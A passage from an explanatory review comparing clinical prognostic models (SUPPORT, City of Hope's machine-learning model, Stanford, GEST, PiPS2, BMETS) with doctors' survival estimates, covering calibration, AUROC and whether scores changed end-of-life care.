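Knaus, Harrell and colleagues (1995), in *The SUPPORT Prognostic Model*, built the survival estimates from data on the first phase's patients. The inputs were diagnosis, age, days in hospital before entering the study, presence of cancer, neurological function, and 11 physiological measurements from the third day of the study. This is a small number by current standards; the Penn score described earlier used 559 inputs.

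The researchers fitted a Cox regression, which predicts a whole survival curve rather than the risk on one date. The baseline curve, *S*₀(*t*), is the share of reference patients still alive on day *t*. A patient's own curve is *S*₀(*t*) raised to the power *k*, where *k* is the patient's death rate divided by the reference rate. If 60% of reference patients are alive on day 180, a patient with twice their death rate has a 0.6² = 36% chance of being alive that day. The model calculates *k* from a weighted sum of the inputs. The SUPPORT model also used curved terms called cubic splines, which allowed both very low and very high values of a measurement to raise the predicted risk.

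The AUROC for survival to 180 days was 0.79 in the first phase and 0.78 in 4,028 patients from the second. Testing on later patients is a harder check than Penn's random split of patients from the same months, although the later patients came from the same five hospitals. Penn's higher AUROC of 0.87 is not directly comparable because its group included many people who were fairly well, and a mixed group is easier to rank than one in which everyone is gravely ill.

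### Doctors' estimates and the model's

On the third day of the study, Knaus and colleagues also asked the patients' doctors for their own estimates. The doctors ranked patients as well as the model did, but the model was slightly better calibrated.

Combining the doctor's estimate with the model's gave better predictions than either alone. The AUROC rose to 0.82, meaning that the combination ranked about 18 in 100 pairs of patients wrongly, compared with 22 for the model alone. It was also better at identifying patients who were very likely to live or very likely to die. The doctors must have known something that was missing from the model's 16 inputs, and the model must have used those inputs in a way that the doctors did not. The computed figure was therefore useful to a doctor in the trial as a second opinion, but not as a replacement for the doctor's own estimate.

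Doctors can rank patients well and still be too optimistic, but Zhong and Lynn found no overall optimism among the cancer patients' doctors. For each of the three diagnoses (advanced colon cancer, advanced lung cancer, and organ failure with cancer), the doctors' average estimate was within 9% of actual survival, and the model's was within 3%. The doctors' estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, depending on the disease and on whether they were for two months or six, and the model always erred in the same direction as the doctors.

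Doctors may have agreed with the model partly because some of them had seen its estimate before giving their own. Zhong and Lynn used estimates that doctors gave between the second and sixth days of the study, and the model's report usually reached the doctors of patients in the trial's intervention group on the third day. This can't explain most of the agreement, though, since fewer than a third of all SUPPORT patients were in the intervention group.

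Zhong and Lynn's second test, which compared each doctor's estimate with the model's, is weaker evidence. They counted any estimate more optimistic than the model's as an error. But if the doctors' estimates improved the model's accuracy, the doctors must sometimes have been right when they disagreed with it. The even split between optimistic and pessimistic disagreements therefore doesn't show how often the doctors were wrong.

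Overoptimism is only one kind of error in probability estimates. *The Covariance Decomposition of the Probability Score* (1995) sets out a method of separating these errors and applies it to estimates by doctors, patients, and the relatives or others who decide for patients. Bias is the gap between the average estimate and the share of patients who survived. Slope is how much higher the estimates were for survivors than for patients who died, and scatter is the variation unrelated to the outcome. By these measures, the SUPPORT doctors had little bias, and adding the model improved their estimates by better separating survivors from patients who died.

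### Why a probability can look better than a length of time

The Chicago doctors estimated how long patients would survive, while the SUPPORT doctors estimated the probability of survival. The SUPPORT death rates show how much this difference alone could affect the results.

*DeepSurv*, a machine-learning paper that reused the SUPPORT data, reports that 68% of the patients died during follow-up, half of them within 58 days. About a third of all patients therefore died within two months, although median survival for the whole group was a little over six months.

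A doctor who knew only these figures would give each patient about a 53% chance of being alive at six months, and the average would be exactly right. If asked how long each patient would live, the same doctor might give the median, say 200 days, which would be more than three times too long for the third of patients who died within 58 days. As in the Chicago study, averaging the ratios of predicted to actual survival would make even an unbiased doctor look optimistic.

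An estimated probability of survival can't be off by as much as an estimated survival time. If a patient dies after a week, a doctor who gave them a 20% chance of living six months made a fairly good estimate, but one who expected them to live a month overestimated their survival fourfold.

The form of the question explains less about the direction of the errors, since a doctor who says 200 days to everyone is too high only about half the time. The Chicago doctors' tendency to overestimate must have had another cause as well, perhaps a habit of answering "how long?" with the outcome they hoped for. Zhong and Lynn thought that hospital patients, or these three conditions, might be easier to judge. Intensive care doctors in *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit*, a 1993 study, also gave reasonably well calibrated probabilities, which fits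 either explanation.

### What reached the doctor

For the trial, Connors and colleagues randomised groups of doctors by specialty, with 2,652 patients in the intervention group and 2,152 in the control group. Randomising by group makes it less likely that doctors who have learned from the reports will also treat control patients, although colleagues in the same hospital can still pick up each other's habits.

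Doctors in the intervention group received a written report with the patient's chance of being alive on each day up to six months, the likely outcome of CPR, and the chance of severe disability at two months. A specially trained nurse met the patient, the family and the staff, asked what the patient wanted, explained the likely outcomes, encouraged attention to pain and helped with planning.

Murphy, Kreling and colleagues (2000), in *Description of the SUPPORT Intervention*, used the nurses' logs to check how much of the intervention was carried out. The prognostic report reached the team on time, on the third day, in 83% of cases. But patients' own preferences were unavailable in the first week for 56% of patients, and reached the team on time for only 39% of the rest, or about 17% of all patients. Information from interviews with relatives and other surrogates partly filled the gap, reaching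 the team on time in 72% of first-week cases. Per patient, nurses averaged 8.5 contacts with the patient, 7.6 with a surrogate, 11.7 with other staff and 3.5 with doctors.

### The results

Connors and colleagues had chosen five outcomes in advance. For each, they calculated a ratio between the intervention and control groups, adjusted for differences between the patients, in which 1 means no difference:

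| Outcome | Adjusted ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Incidence or timing of do-not-resuscitate orders | 1.02 | 0.90 to 1.15 |
| Doctors' knowledge that a patient did not want resuscitation | 1.22 | 0.99 to 1.49 |
| Days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma before death | 0.97 | 0.87 to 1.07 |
| Reported pain | 1.15 | 1.00 to 1.33 |
| Use of hospital resources | 1.05 | 0.99 to 1.12 |

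The outcome closest to a benefit was doctors' knowledge of patients' wishes, but chance could explain the difference. Reported pain was, if anything, worse in the intervention group. Doctors discussed CPR preferences with 40% of intervention patients, barely more than the 37% of control patients.

The trial was large enough that it probably didn't miss a large effect. The confidence interval for days in intensive care, on a ventilator or in a coma makes a reduction of more than 13% unlikely. But because the same patients got both the report and the nurse, the trial can't show what either would have done alone. One could have hidden a benefit from the other only by doing harm, which seems unlikely.

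### Why care did not change

Lynn, DeVries and colleagues (2000), in *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention*, sorted critics' explanations for the trial's failure into 11 groups. Some critics said that doctors could too easily ignore the nurses, that the approach was too polite, that the reports presented the information badly, or that the project overlooked patients' primary care doctors. Others thought that the nurses needed to start earlier or that the researchers had measured the wrong outcomes. Lynn and colleagues examined ten of the groups and concluded that none of them alone adequately explained the failure. Several of the reviewers had worked on SUPPORT and so had an interest in defending its design. They also rejected the explanations one at a time, so a combination of them could still have caused the failure.

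**Unread or undiscussed reports.** The logs show that the reports arrived but not whether doctors read them. The nurses had 3.5 contacts with doctors per patient, less than a third as many as with other staff, and the small rise in conversations about CPR suggests that few doctors discussed the reports with patients. Murphy and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the nurses had carried out the programme "vigorously and completely". The nurses doubted that the analysis would find any effect.

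Even a doctor who read the report may not have known what to do with it. Thibault (1997), in *Prognosis and Clinical Predictive Models for Critically Ill Patients*, explained that clinicians were wary of such numbers because a model can correctly predict 50 deaths among 100 patients without helping to tell which 50 will die. Thibault also thought that models were least trustworthy at the extremes, where a doctor would most want certainty before stopping treatment. According to Lynn (2005), in *Living long in fragile health*, the typical heart failure patient who dies today had an even chance yesterday of living another six months, so a doctor who waits for a decisive prognosis will often still be waiting when the patient dies.

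Tsalatsanis, Barnes and colleagues (2011), in *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis*, argued that SUPPORT failed because nobody had tied the probability to a decision or made it available in real time at the bedside. They proposed asking patients to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would regret missing hospice when they needed it (*a*) and entering it unnecessarily (*b*). Under their method, a patient should enter hospice once the risk of death within six months reaches 1/(1 + *a*/*b*), so a patient who answers 50 and 25 has a threshold of 33%. They built a website to do the calculation but had not yet tested it in a trial. A patient with a 33% risk would often not meet Medicare's six-month requirement for hospice.

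The doctors ranked patients as well as the model did and were not too optimistic on average, at least about those with cancer, so the reports had little optimism to correct. This is the most important limit on what SUPPORT can show about risk scores, since a correction can't be expected to help doctors who don't make the error. It doesn't fully explain the trial's result, because the model did add information about individual patients. But it fits the late do-not-resuscitate orders, which doctors with accurate expectations could have written sooner.

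Many patients did not want the conversations that SUPPORT's nurses were there to encourage. *Half of dying patients refuse to talk about it* (1997), a news report on a SUPPORT study, quotes its senior author, Russell Phillips, as saying that a quarter of the patients who did not want to discuss their preferences also did not want life-sustaining treatment. These patients risked getting treatment they would have refused. *The Care of Dying Patients* (Feinberg, 1997), an editorial on SUPPORT, describes a wider ambivalence among Americans. Only about 15% had written instructions for their care, and few used hospice, perhaps because entering it meant accepting defeat. Reluctance to talk can explain why conversations did not increase, but it does not explain patients' pain well, because pain could be treated without discussing prognosis.

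**Institutional habit.** Zhong and Lynn argued that routine outweighs what patients want, citing the link between local hospital beds and the place of death. Lynn, Arkes and colleagues developed the argument in *Rethinking Fundamental Assumptions* (2000), proposing that changes to payment and routine care would achieve more than better decisions by individual doctors and patients. The evidence is indirect because the trial did not vary routines, but habit can explain all five results, including the one on pain, which the other explanations struggle with. Doctors persuaded by a bleak report also had almost nowhere to refer patients because, according to GeriPal, palliative care programmes were practically unheard of in hospitals at the time.

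In a 2005 essay in the collection *Improving End of Life Care* by Asch, Burt and colleagues, Lynn compares the problem with childbirth. Women once had to argue for each thing they wanted, such as time with their newborn, until hospitals made these things routine. Lynn wanted care near death to run "on autopilot" in the same way, so that patients would get roughly the right care even if nobody made a strong choice. Connors and colleagues had also concluded that "more proactive and forceful measures" might be needed, and later trials attached reminders to a risk score instead of giving doctors only the number.

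## City of Hope and Stanford: are the scores more accurate than the doctors?

In the SUPPORT trial, doctors ranked their patients as well as a model with 16 inputs did. Newer scores use hundreds of inputs and records from many more patients, so they might do better. A fair test needs predictions from a doctor and a score for the same patients at about the same time, and the doctor must not see the score first.

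Zachariah, Rossi and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Comparison of Medical Oncologists and a Machine Learning Model*, ran such a test at City of Hope, a cancer centre in Duarte, California. From December 2019, whenever clinicians there ordered new drug treatment for a patient whose solid tumour had spread, they had to answer a version of the surprise question: would they be surprised if the patient died within three months? Fifty-seven doctors and 17 advanced practice clinicians, such as nurse practitioners, answered.

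A gradient-boosting model estimated each patient's risk of death within 90 days from 493 inputs, including laboratory results, bedside measurements and diagnoses. The team had trained it on the records of 28,484 patients and ran it for 20 months without showing clinicians its output. The researchers paired each clinician's answer with the most recent score from the previous 30 days, which gave 3,099 pairs for 2,041 patients. Half of the scores were at most three days older than the answer.

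### Fewer false flags, but as many missed deaths

Clinicians in effect flagged a patient when they said they would not be surprised by the patient's death. The researchers set the model's threshold to match the clinicians' sensitivity, about 30%, and then compared positive predictive values, the share of flagged patients who died within three months. This was 34.8% for the clinicians and 60.0% for the model. The gap of 25.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.5 to 31.9) is very unlikely to be due to chance.

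The published rates can be turned into counts per 1,000 predictions. The table below does this for all patients and for those with gastrointestinal cancers, the largest group:

| Per 1,000 predictions | Clinicians, all cancers | Model, all cancers | Clinicians, gastrointestinal | Model, gastrointestinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within three months | 152 | 144 | 154 | 144 |
| Patients flagged | 130 | 71 | 247 | 173 |
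| Flagged patients who died | 45 | 42 | 80 | 76 |
| False flags | 85 | 28 | 167 | 97 |
| Deaths missed | 107 | 102 | 74 | 68 |

Rounding makes some columns add up to one more or less than they should. The death rates for clinicians and the model differ slightly, presumably because the model's 90 days began a little earlier. Zachariah and colleagues say in their discussion that clinicians flagged 14.1% of cases and the model 7.7%, or 141 and 77 per 1,000, slightly more than their results table implies. By either count, the model flagged a little over half as many patients as the clinicians did.

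At this threshold, the model's only advantage is fewer false flags, 28 against the clinicians' 85. The clinicians missed 107 of 152 deaths and the model missed 102 of 144, about 70% in both cases. These rates are equal because the researchers matched the sensitivities, but they matter for anyone hoping that a score will correct overoptimism, because a hospital that replaced its clinicians' answers with the model at this threshold would leave about as many dying patients unflagged. Clinicians would have fewer conversations with patients who were not about to die, although a talk about goals may still be worthwhile for someone with metastatic cancer.

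A lower threshold would identify more of the deaths but also produce more false flags. The gastrointestinal columns give a rough idea of the tradeoff, because clinicians in that group flagged many more patients and the researchers lowered the model's threshold to match. The model's AUROC there (0.81) and the death rate were almost the same as for all cancers. Compared with the higher threshold, the model identified 34 more deaths per 1,000 predictions and produced 69 more false flags, or about two for each extra death. It still missed nearly half of the deaths. Its lead over the clinicians in positive predictive value also shrank, to 43.8% against 32.5%.

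### A yes or no against a probability

Zachariah and colleagues also report an AUROC of 0.81 for the model and 0.60 for the clinicians, which makes the clinicians look barely better than chance. Most of that gap arises because the clinicians could answer only yes or no, so all the patients they flagged were tied with one another, as were all the patients they didn't flag. With only two possible answers, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity (the share of survivors who were not flagged). For the clinicians, that is the average of 29.7% and 90.0%, or 0.60.

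When the model's probabilities are converted to yes or no at the matched threshold, its sensitivity is 29.5% and its specificity 96.7%, which average to an AUROC of 0.63. The other 18 points of its full AUROC come from the finer ranking that probabilities allow. Clinicians might also have ranked patients more finely if they had given probabilities. The comparison of positive predictive values is fairer because it treats both predictions as yes or no, but it covers only one threshold for the model.

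The model's advantage was concentrated among patients very close to death. When the researchers excluded predictions made within about 36 days of a death, the model and clinicians had similar positive predictive values. Half of the deaths that the model correctly flagged came within 28.5 days, compared with 37.5 days for the clinicians. Hospitals can't exclude these patients in practice, because nobody knows beforehand who they are, and a month's warning is still useful. But a month is a short time to arrange palliative care, and well under the three months of hospice that doctors in the Chicago study considered ideal.

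Some of the other limitations probably favour neither the model nor the clinicians. Reports of deaths outside the hospital could take up to six months to arrive, and the gap between the model and the clinicians widened slowly as they came in. Almost 96% of the predictions came from the main academic centre, because the model relied on laboratory tests that the community clinics rarely ordered. The model had a higher positive predictive value than the clinicians in all five cancer groups, but in three of them (lung, rare, and genitourinary including gynaecological) chance could explain the difference.

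### What clinicians mean by surprise

The City of Hope clinicians used the surprise question very differently. Lung cancer patients had the highest death rate, 22.8% within three months, but their clinicians flagged only about 47 patients per 1,000 predictions and identified fewer than one in ten of those who died. More than a fifth of the patients they did not flag died within three months. Clinicians treating gastrointestinal cancers flagged far more patients than went on to die.

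The lung cancer figures look like overoptimism but don't prove it, because two doctors who judge a patient's risk identically can give opposite answers to the question. Zachariah and colleagues suggest that most of their clinicians were being cautious and flagged only the patients they were surer about.

Clinicians may also have flagged fewer patients because the question appeared while they were ordering a new treatment, when they probably expected the patient to live long enough to benefit from it.

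The best evidence of optimism in the study is how seldom clinicians revised their answers. They answered the question more than once for 708 patients, as treatments changed, but changed their answer for only 31. Actual survival warranted a change for 155. A score recomputed with each new set of laboratory results could correct this kind of error, and the model's lead in positive predictive value was larger in this group (64.2% against 35.8% for clinicians) than among patients for whom clinicians answered only once (49.0% against 33.1%).

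Elsewhere, clinicians have flagged a much larger share of the patients who die. *The utility of the surprise question*, a meta-analysis of 59 studies, pooled 88,268 answers and found a sensitivity of 71.4% and a specificity of 74.0%. For patients with cancer, the sensitivity was 83.8% and the specificity 67.3%. Most of these clinicians considered periods longer than three months, which makes death less surprising, and many of their patients were in mixed groups, which are easier to sort. Even so, the 30% at City of Hope was an easy standard for a model to match.

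Many of those flags are false. In *The Surprise Question and clinician-predicted prognosis*, another meta-analysis, 38% of the patients flagged in studies of one-year survival died within the year. Results also differ by specialty. According to *The ‘Surprise’ Question in Haemato-Oncology*, doctors would have been surprised by 41 of the 53 deaths within a year among patients with blood disorders, but by only 22 of the 52 among patients with solid cancers.

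*Improving End-of-Life Screening in the Emergency Department With Collaborative Artificial Intelligence* (Haimovich, Erion-Barner and colleagues, 2026) compared emergency doctors' answers to the surprise question with predictions from the Geriatric End-of-Life Screening Tool (GEST), a model that uses laboratory results, vital signs, age and medical history. The doctors were asked whether they would be surprised if a patient aged 65 or over died within six months. Of the 3,479 patients for whom doctors answered, 13.3% died within that period.

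These doctors flagged 83.8% of the patients who died, but also about half of those who survived. At the same sensitivity, GEST had a specificity of 61.5%, against the doctors' 50.8%. Per 1,000 patients, both would find 111 of the 133 deaths, but GEST would produce 334 false flags and the doctors 427. If its threshold were lowered until it produced as many false flags as the doctors, GEST would find 120 deaths, nine more than they did. These gains are modest, and the result is incomplete because the doctors answered for only 38% of eligible patients. They may have skipped the question for patients who were especially well, especially ill or seen on a busy day.

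### When the doctor and the model agree

A hospital could flag patients only when the clinician and the model agree. At City of Hope, 68.6% of the patients flagged by both died within three months, a higher share than for either alone. But sensitivity fell to 12.5%. Per 1,000 predictions, the rule flagged 28 patients, 19 of whom died, and missed 133 deaths. Requiring agreement makes a flag more likely to be correct, which might suit a costly or risky decision. But it works badly as a safeguard against overoptimism, because an optimistic doctor can cancel the model's warning.

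The alternative is to flag every patient whom either the model or the doctor flagged. Zachariah and colleagues do not report results for this rule, but the results can be estimated from their figures. Adding the two sets of flags and subtracting the overlap gives about 173 flagged patients per 1,000 predictions, of whom about 68 would die. That is about 45% of the deaths, or about 50% more than either found alone.

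Lowering the model's threshold would probably have worked as well as adding the clinicians' yes-or-no answers. In gastrointestinal cancers, the model alone also flagged 173 patients, 76 of whom died. This comparison is rough because it involves different patients, but it suggests that the clinicians' answers added little to the model's probability at City of Hope.

The hospital later gave clinicians a way to say whether they agree with the model during routine care. *AI Mortality Predictor Enhances End-of-Life Care and Palliative Support* (Bayer, 2024) describes an alert that interrupts the clinician when the model flags a patient in hospital. The alert lists the six factors that most influenced the prediction and lets the clinician confirm whether they agree. It also offers note templates for a conversation about goals and an order for palliative care.

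Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026), in *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them*, studied how useful such agreement is in another hospital system. Doctors there received an alert when a deep-learning model rated a patient's risk of death as high, and could mark whether they agreed. Over four years they responded to 1,830 alerts and disagreed with 15.7% of them, more often when the patient was younger or less severely ill. The researchers then tested whether counting only the alerts that doctors agreed with or raising the alert threshold from 25% to 50% would better predict death within 30 days.

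Neither the scores nor the doctors distinguished well between patients who died and those who did not. The AUROC was between 0.55 and 0.57 for both, although these patients had all been flagged already, which makes them harder to tell apart. Relying on the doctors' agreement kept more of the patients who died flagged, but also more of those who did not. Doctors who agreed with an alert were also much more likely to record a conversation about goals, refer the patient to palliative care or change the resuscitation order. This doesn't show that agreement caused these actions, since a doctor who was already planning a conversation had reason to agree. The doctors also saw the alert before they responded, so their answers were not independent of the score.

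### Stanford's radiation oncologists

Researchers at Stanford compared a model with doctors' estimates of life expectancy, which can distinguish between patients more finely than a yes or no answer. In *Automated model versus treating physician for predicting survival time*, Gensheimer, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) fitted a machine learning model to the records of 14,600 patients with metastatic cancer. The model used data including laboratory results, vital signs and the text of clinicians' notes to predict the full distribution of a patient's survival time. The researchers also compared it with a traditional model based only on performance status, a rating of how well a patient manages daily activities.

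In 2015 and 2016, 899 patients who were having radiotherapy for metastatic cancer joined a study in which their radiation oncologist estimated how long they would live. The comparison covered 879 courses of treatment in 685 of these patients. Their median survival was 11.7 months, so about half were alive after a year, which was the point at which the researchers measured the AUROC:

| Prediction of one-year survival | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
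|---|---|---|
| Treating physician | 0.72 | 0.63 to 0.81 |
| Machine learning model | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.81 |
| Traditional model | 0.68 | 0.65 to 0.71 |

The model ranked about 23 in every 100 pairs of patients wrongly, and the physicians about 28. This gap is much smaller than the one between 0.81 and 0.60 at City of Hope. It is also less certain, because the physicians' confidence interval contains all of the model's.

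A second measure, the C-index, gives a similar result without depending on a single date. It is the chance that, of two randomly chosen patients, the one who lived longer also had the longer prediction. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, reports a C-index of 0.70 for the machine learning model, 0.67 for the physicians and 0.64 for the traditional model. Combining the physicians' predictions with the machine learning model's gave the best results, as a combination had in SUPPORT, but Stanford HAI doesn't say how large the gain was.

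The physicians were imprecise rather than strongly optimistic. *Predicting Survival for Patients with Metastatic Disease* (Benson, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) had already analysed what appears to be almost the same set of predictions, 877 of them from 22 radiation oncologists. It counted a prediction as accurate if predicted and actual survival fell in the same band: up to six months, six to twelve months, one to two years, or longer. By that rule, 39.7% were accurate, 33.9% were too long and 26.5% were too short. Physicians with more experience were not more accurate, unlike in the Chicago study.

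The Stanford physicians' errors were spread so evenly that they left only a mild overall bias for a score to correct. A score would have helped the physicians mainly to judge better which patients would live longer than others.

The emergency department study also tested a combination, but adding the doctor's surprise answer to GEST raised the AUROC only from 0.79 to 0.80. It did improve calibration, cutting the average gap between predicted and observed risk from about 4 percentage points to 1. Some of that improvement may have come from fitting a new equation to the hospital's own patients, which would tend to correct GEST's probabilities even without the doctor's answer.

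Haimovich and colleagues proposed that GEST sort every patient first and that doctors answer the surprise question only for those at intermediate risk, as few as 5% of the total. This would save doctors a great deal of time, but if GEST wrongly rated a patient as low risk, no doctor's answer could catch the error.

Only a very small study has compared clinicians' accuracy before and after help from a recent model. In *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (2026), four clinicians predicted which intensive care patients would die. Working alone, one did better than the model, one did about as well and two did worse. With the model's help, three of the four did better than the model alone. Four people are too few to support a general conclusion.

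### PiPS2: a bedside score against a doctor and a nurse

Clinicians look better when they specialise in palliative care and can consult each other. *The Prognosis in Palliative care Study II (PiPS2)* (Stone, Kalpakidou and colleagues, 2021) reports on a British study of 1,833 patients from 27 palliative care services, the same patients whose clinicians' time-band and probability estimates were discussed earlier. The study's main purpose was to test two scores, PiPS-A and PiPS-B, and compare them with an estimate that a doctor and a nurse had agreed on.

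The PiPS scores need far less data than the American models. PiPS-A uses bedside observations such as pulse, loss of appetite, a short memory test and a rating of general health. PiPS-B adds blood results, including C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation. Each score uses two equations, one for the chance of surviving 14 days and one for 56 days, to place a patient in one of three groups: "days" (under 14), "weeks" (14 to 55) or "months" (56 or more). The doctor and nurse each chose one of the same three groups separately, then discussed it if they disagreed.

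PiPS-B was almost exactly as accurate as the clinicians' agreed estimate. Of the 1,484 patients with complete data, PiPS-B put 910 in the right survival group and the clinicians put 914, about 61% each. The study was large enough to detect a difference of five percentage points, so neither can have been much better. PiPS-A, which doesn't use a blood test, was right for 56% of a slightly larger set of patients, while the clinicians were right for 62%.

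Equal totals hid many differences over individual patients:

| | Clinicians right | Clinicians wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PiPS-B right | 685 | 225 |
| PiPS-B wrong | 229 | 345 |

For 454 patients, nearly a third, either the doctor or the score was right and the other was wrong. Always choosing the right one would have given correct predictions for about 77% of all patients, well above 61%. Nobody can know in advance which to believe, but 77% is the upper limit on what choosing between them could achieve. Both were wrong about 345 patients, which suggests how much of the uncertainty neither bedside judgement nor this score could remove.

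The clinicians' errors in PiPS2 were mostly optimistic. Stone and colleagues report 1,134 correct predictions among the 1,831 patients with an agreed estimate. By their counts, 503 of the other estimates were too long and 194 were too short. The clinicians placed 188 patients in the "days" group, but 405 died within that time. Yet the same doctors' average probabilities of survival were close to perfect, as they had been in SUPPORT. Part of the reason may be that a clinician who has to choose one group will pick the most likely one. A patient with a 40% risk of dying within two weeks then goes into "weeks" or "months", and four in ten such patients will count as overestimates.

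Doctors also missed most of the deaths that occurred within a week. They predicted death within a week for 122 patients and were right about 94 of them (77%), but 251 patients died in that time, so the sensitivity was only 37%. The City of Hope clinicians also flagged few patients, but their flags were much less likely to be right.

PiPS-B14, the equation for 14-day survival, had an AUROC of 0.84 but slightly overestimated survival, most noticeably for patients whose predicted chance was between 57% and 74%. Its calibration slope was 0.84, where 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, often because the model has fitted chance patterns.

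Stone, Vickerstaff and colleagues (2021), in *Prognostic tools or clinical predictions*, tested four other, older tools on the PiPS2 patients and found none better than the clinicians. The Palliative Prognostic Index was clearly worse than the clinicians at predicting who would live three or six weeks. The Palliative Prognostic score only equalled the clinician's own estimate, even though that estimate is one of its inputs.

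The Feliu Prognostic Nomogram, a chart that converts blood results and other facts into a probability, greatly underestimated 60-day survival. Its typical estimate was 29%, but 47% of the patients lived that long. The clinicians' typical estimate of 50% was much closer.

PiPS2 and the American studies probably reached different results partly because they compared the scores with different human estimates. City of Hope and Stanford compared their models with one clinician's answer. PiPS2 compared its score with the judgment of two professionals, and most of the doctors and almost all of the nurses worked in palliative care. In its original development study, PiPS-B was more accurate than a doctor or a nurse alone, but not significantly more accurate than the two together. A Korean study of 202 patients, cited by Stone and colleagues, also found PiPS more accurate than doctors' own estimates.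 PiPS-B might therefore serve as a second opinion for a doctor who has no experienced colleague to ask.

Some clinicians saw a use for the score even though it was no more accurate than they were. In interviews with 32 health professionals, a palliative care consultant said it could help persuade hospital colleagues that a patient had only weeks or months left, and an oncologist thought it would give doctors more confidence in their predictions. One general practitioner questioned the ethics of taking blood from dying people at home, and another said they would always trust their own clinical judgement over a statistical tool.

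## Two experiments with written cases: do doctors change their estimates when shown a score?

Even an accurate score can correct a doctor's optimism only if the doctor revises the estimate after seeing it. The City of Hope and Stanford studies could not test this, because they compared doctors and models working separately. Two American experiments tested it with written cases. Doctors read about a patient, estimated how long the patient would live, and later answered the same questions again after seeing a computed prediction. In both experiments their estimates improved, but their recommendations about hospice or palliative care hardly changed.

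### The Johns Hopkins pilot

The first experiment concerned patients whose cancer had spread to the bones, where radiotherapy can relieve pain. The best course depends partly on how long the patient will live. A doctoral thesis by Alcorn (2019), *Improving Providers’ Survival Estimates and Selection of Prognosis- and Guidelines-Appropriate Radiotherapy Regimens*, summarises trials in which a single session relieved pain as well as a longer course did, usually for three to seven months. But 20% of patients who had one session later needed more radiotherapy, compared with 8% of those who had a longer course. A patient with two months to live therefore gains little from having ten sessions instead of one, while a patient with two years might benefit. At Johns Hopkins, the Baltimore hospital where Alcorn worked, only 8% of patients had a single session as their last course of radiotherapy to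 the bone.

Alcorn's team built a model called BMETS (Bone Metastases Ensemble Trees for Survival) from the records of 397 Johns Hopkins patients. It is a random forest that predicts a survival curve from 27 inputs, such as cancer type, recent weight loss and use of opioid painkillers. A web tool shows the doctor the patient's curve, along with written advice on radiotherapy, surgery, drug treatment and hospice.

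In the pilot study *Evaluation of the Clinical Utility of the Bone Metastases Ensemble Trees* (Alcorn, LaVigne and colleagues, 2022), ten radiation oncologists, five of them trainees, read summaries of 55 real past cases. Three to four weeks later they read the same cases again, this time with the model's output. For each case, the researchers refitted the model without that patient, so the patient's own outcome could not influence the prediction.

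The patients had lived an average of 5.9 months. The doctors' answers changed as follows:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average survival estimate | 7.9 months | 6.9 months |
| Correct about survival to 3 months | 72% | 79% |
| Correct about survival to 6 months | 64% | 71% |
| Correct about survival to 12 months | 70% | 81% |
| Median confidence in the estimate (1 to 10) | 6 | 8 |
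| Median likelihood of telling the patient (1 to 10) | 6 | 8 |
| Recommended a single session of radiotherapy | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| Recommended open surgery | 28.7% | 38.6% |
| Recommended drug treatment for the cancer | 82.5% | 80.8% |
| Recommended hospice | 55.8% | 53.1% |

The tool roughly halved the doctors' overestimate, from about two months to one. It also reduced their errors about individual patients, though these remained large. The published averages and standard deviations imply a typical error (the square root of the average squared error) of about 4.6 months without the tool and 3.6 months with it. Predicting the group's true average survival of 5.9 months for every patient would have produced a typical error of 4.0 months, so the doctors did slightly worse than this without the tool and slightly better with it.

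Even with the tool, the doctors missed most of the deaths that occurred within three months. They predicted 15% of these deaths without the tool and 33% with it, according to the figures in Alcorn's thesis. For deaths within six months, the limit for hospice under Medicare, the share rose from 57% to 74%.

The doctors could not enter an estimate longer than 12 months, which probably hid some optimism. About a fifth of the patients lived at least that long, so no doctor could overestimate their survival. Alcorn and colleagues divide the average estimate by the average survival, which gives 1.33 without the tool and 1.17 with it. They compare these ratios with others as high as 5.3, but that figure is the Chicago study's inflated average, so the comparison makes the pilot's doctors look better than it should.

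The rise in confidence could be useful, because doctors in the Chicago study who were unsure of an estimate were more likely to prefer giving the patient no figure. But doctors can be more confident than their accuracy justifies. Doctors using the tool still put 57% of patients in the wrong one of four survival bands. Their instructions, Johns Hopkins' *BMETS Assessment Tutorial*, warned that the predicted median could be too long or too short for any one patient.

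The pilot had no control group, and every doctor worked without the tool first. Some of the improvement could have come from rereading the cases or from guessing that the researchers hoped for shorter estimates. The published procedure doesn't mention feedback between the two rounds, so the doctors had little chance to learn from their mistakes, and practice alone probably doesn't explain the whole change. The statistical tests treated about 550 answers from ten doctors as independent. Doctors tend to repeat their habits from case to case, so the results are less certain than the tests imply. Alcorn and colleagues say they had too few doctors to adjust for this.

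### What the pilot's doctors recommended

Alcorn and colleagues counted a radiotherapy choice as matching the prognosis if a patient who died within three months got at most one session and a patient who lived longer got more. Matches rose from 70% to 76% with the tool. But about 70% of the patients lived at least three months, so a doctor who always chose more than one session would also have matched about 70% of the time. The tool shifted some choices in the right direction, and use of the longest and most intensive courses fell from 12.6% to 9.1%, but most choices did not change.

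The increase in surgery is hard to attribute to the survival estimates, which had become shorter on average, because a shorter life expectancy is normally a reason to avoid a major operation. A more likely cause is the tool's written advice, which by default was that there was no definite reason against surgery. The pilot therefore can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the advice printed beside it.

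Hospice recommendations did not rise, even though doctors now expected more patients to die within six months. Alcorn and colleagues call for more work on why doctors still did not follow hospice guidelines. Optimism does not seem to have kept doctors in the pilot from recommending hospice, since they recommended it in 55.8% of their answers without the tool, slightly more than the 52.7% of patients who died within six months.

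The published match rates give a rough idea of who those patients were. Without the tool, the doctors recommended hospice for about 71% of the patients who died within six months, although they had predicted death within that time for only 57% of them. With the tool, the figures were about 73% and 74%, so the doctors' estimates now roughly matched the recommendations they were already making. The tool's main effect on hospice recommendations may have been to reduce them for patients who lived longer than six months, from about 39% to 31%, but chance could explain the overall improvement in matching.

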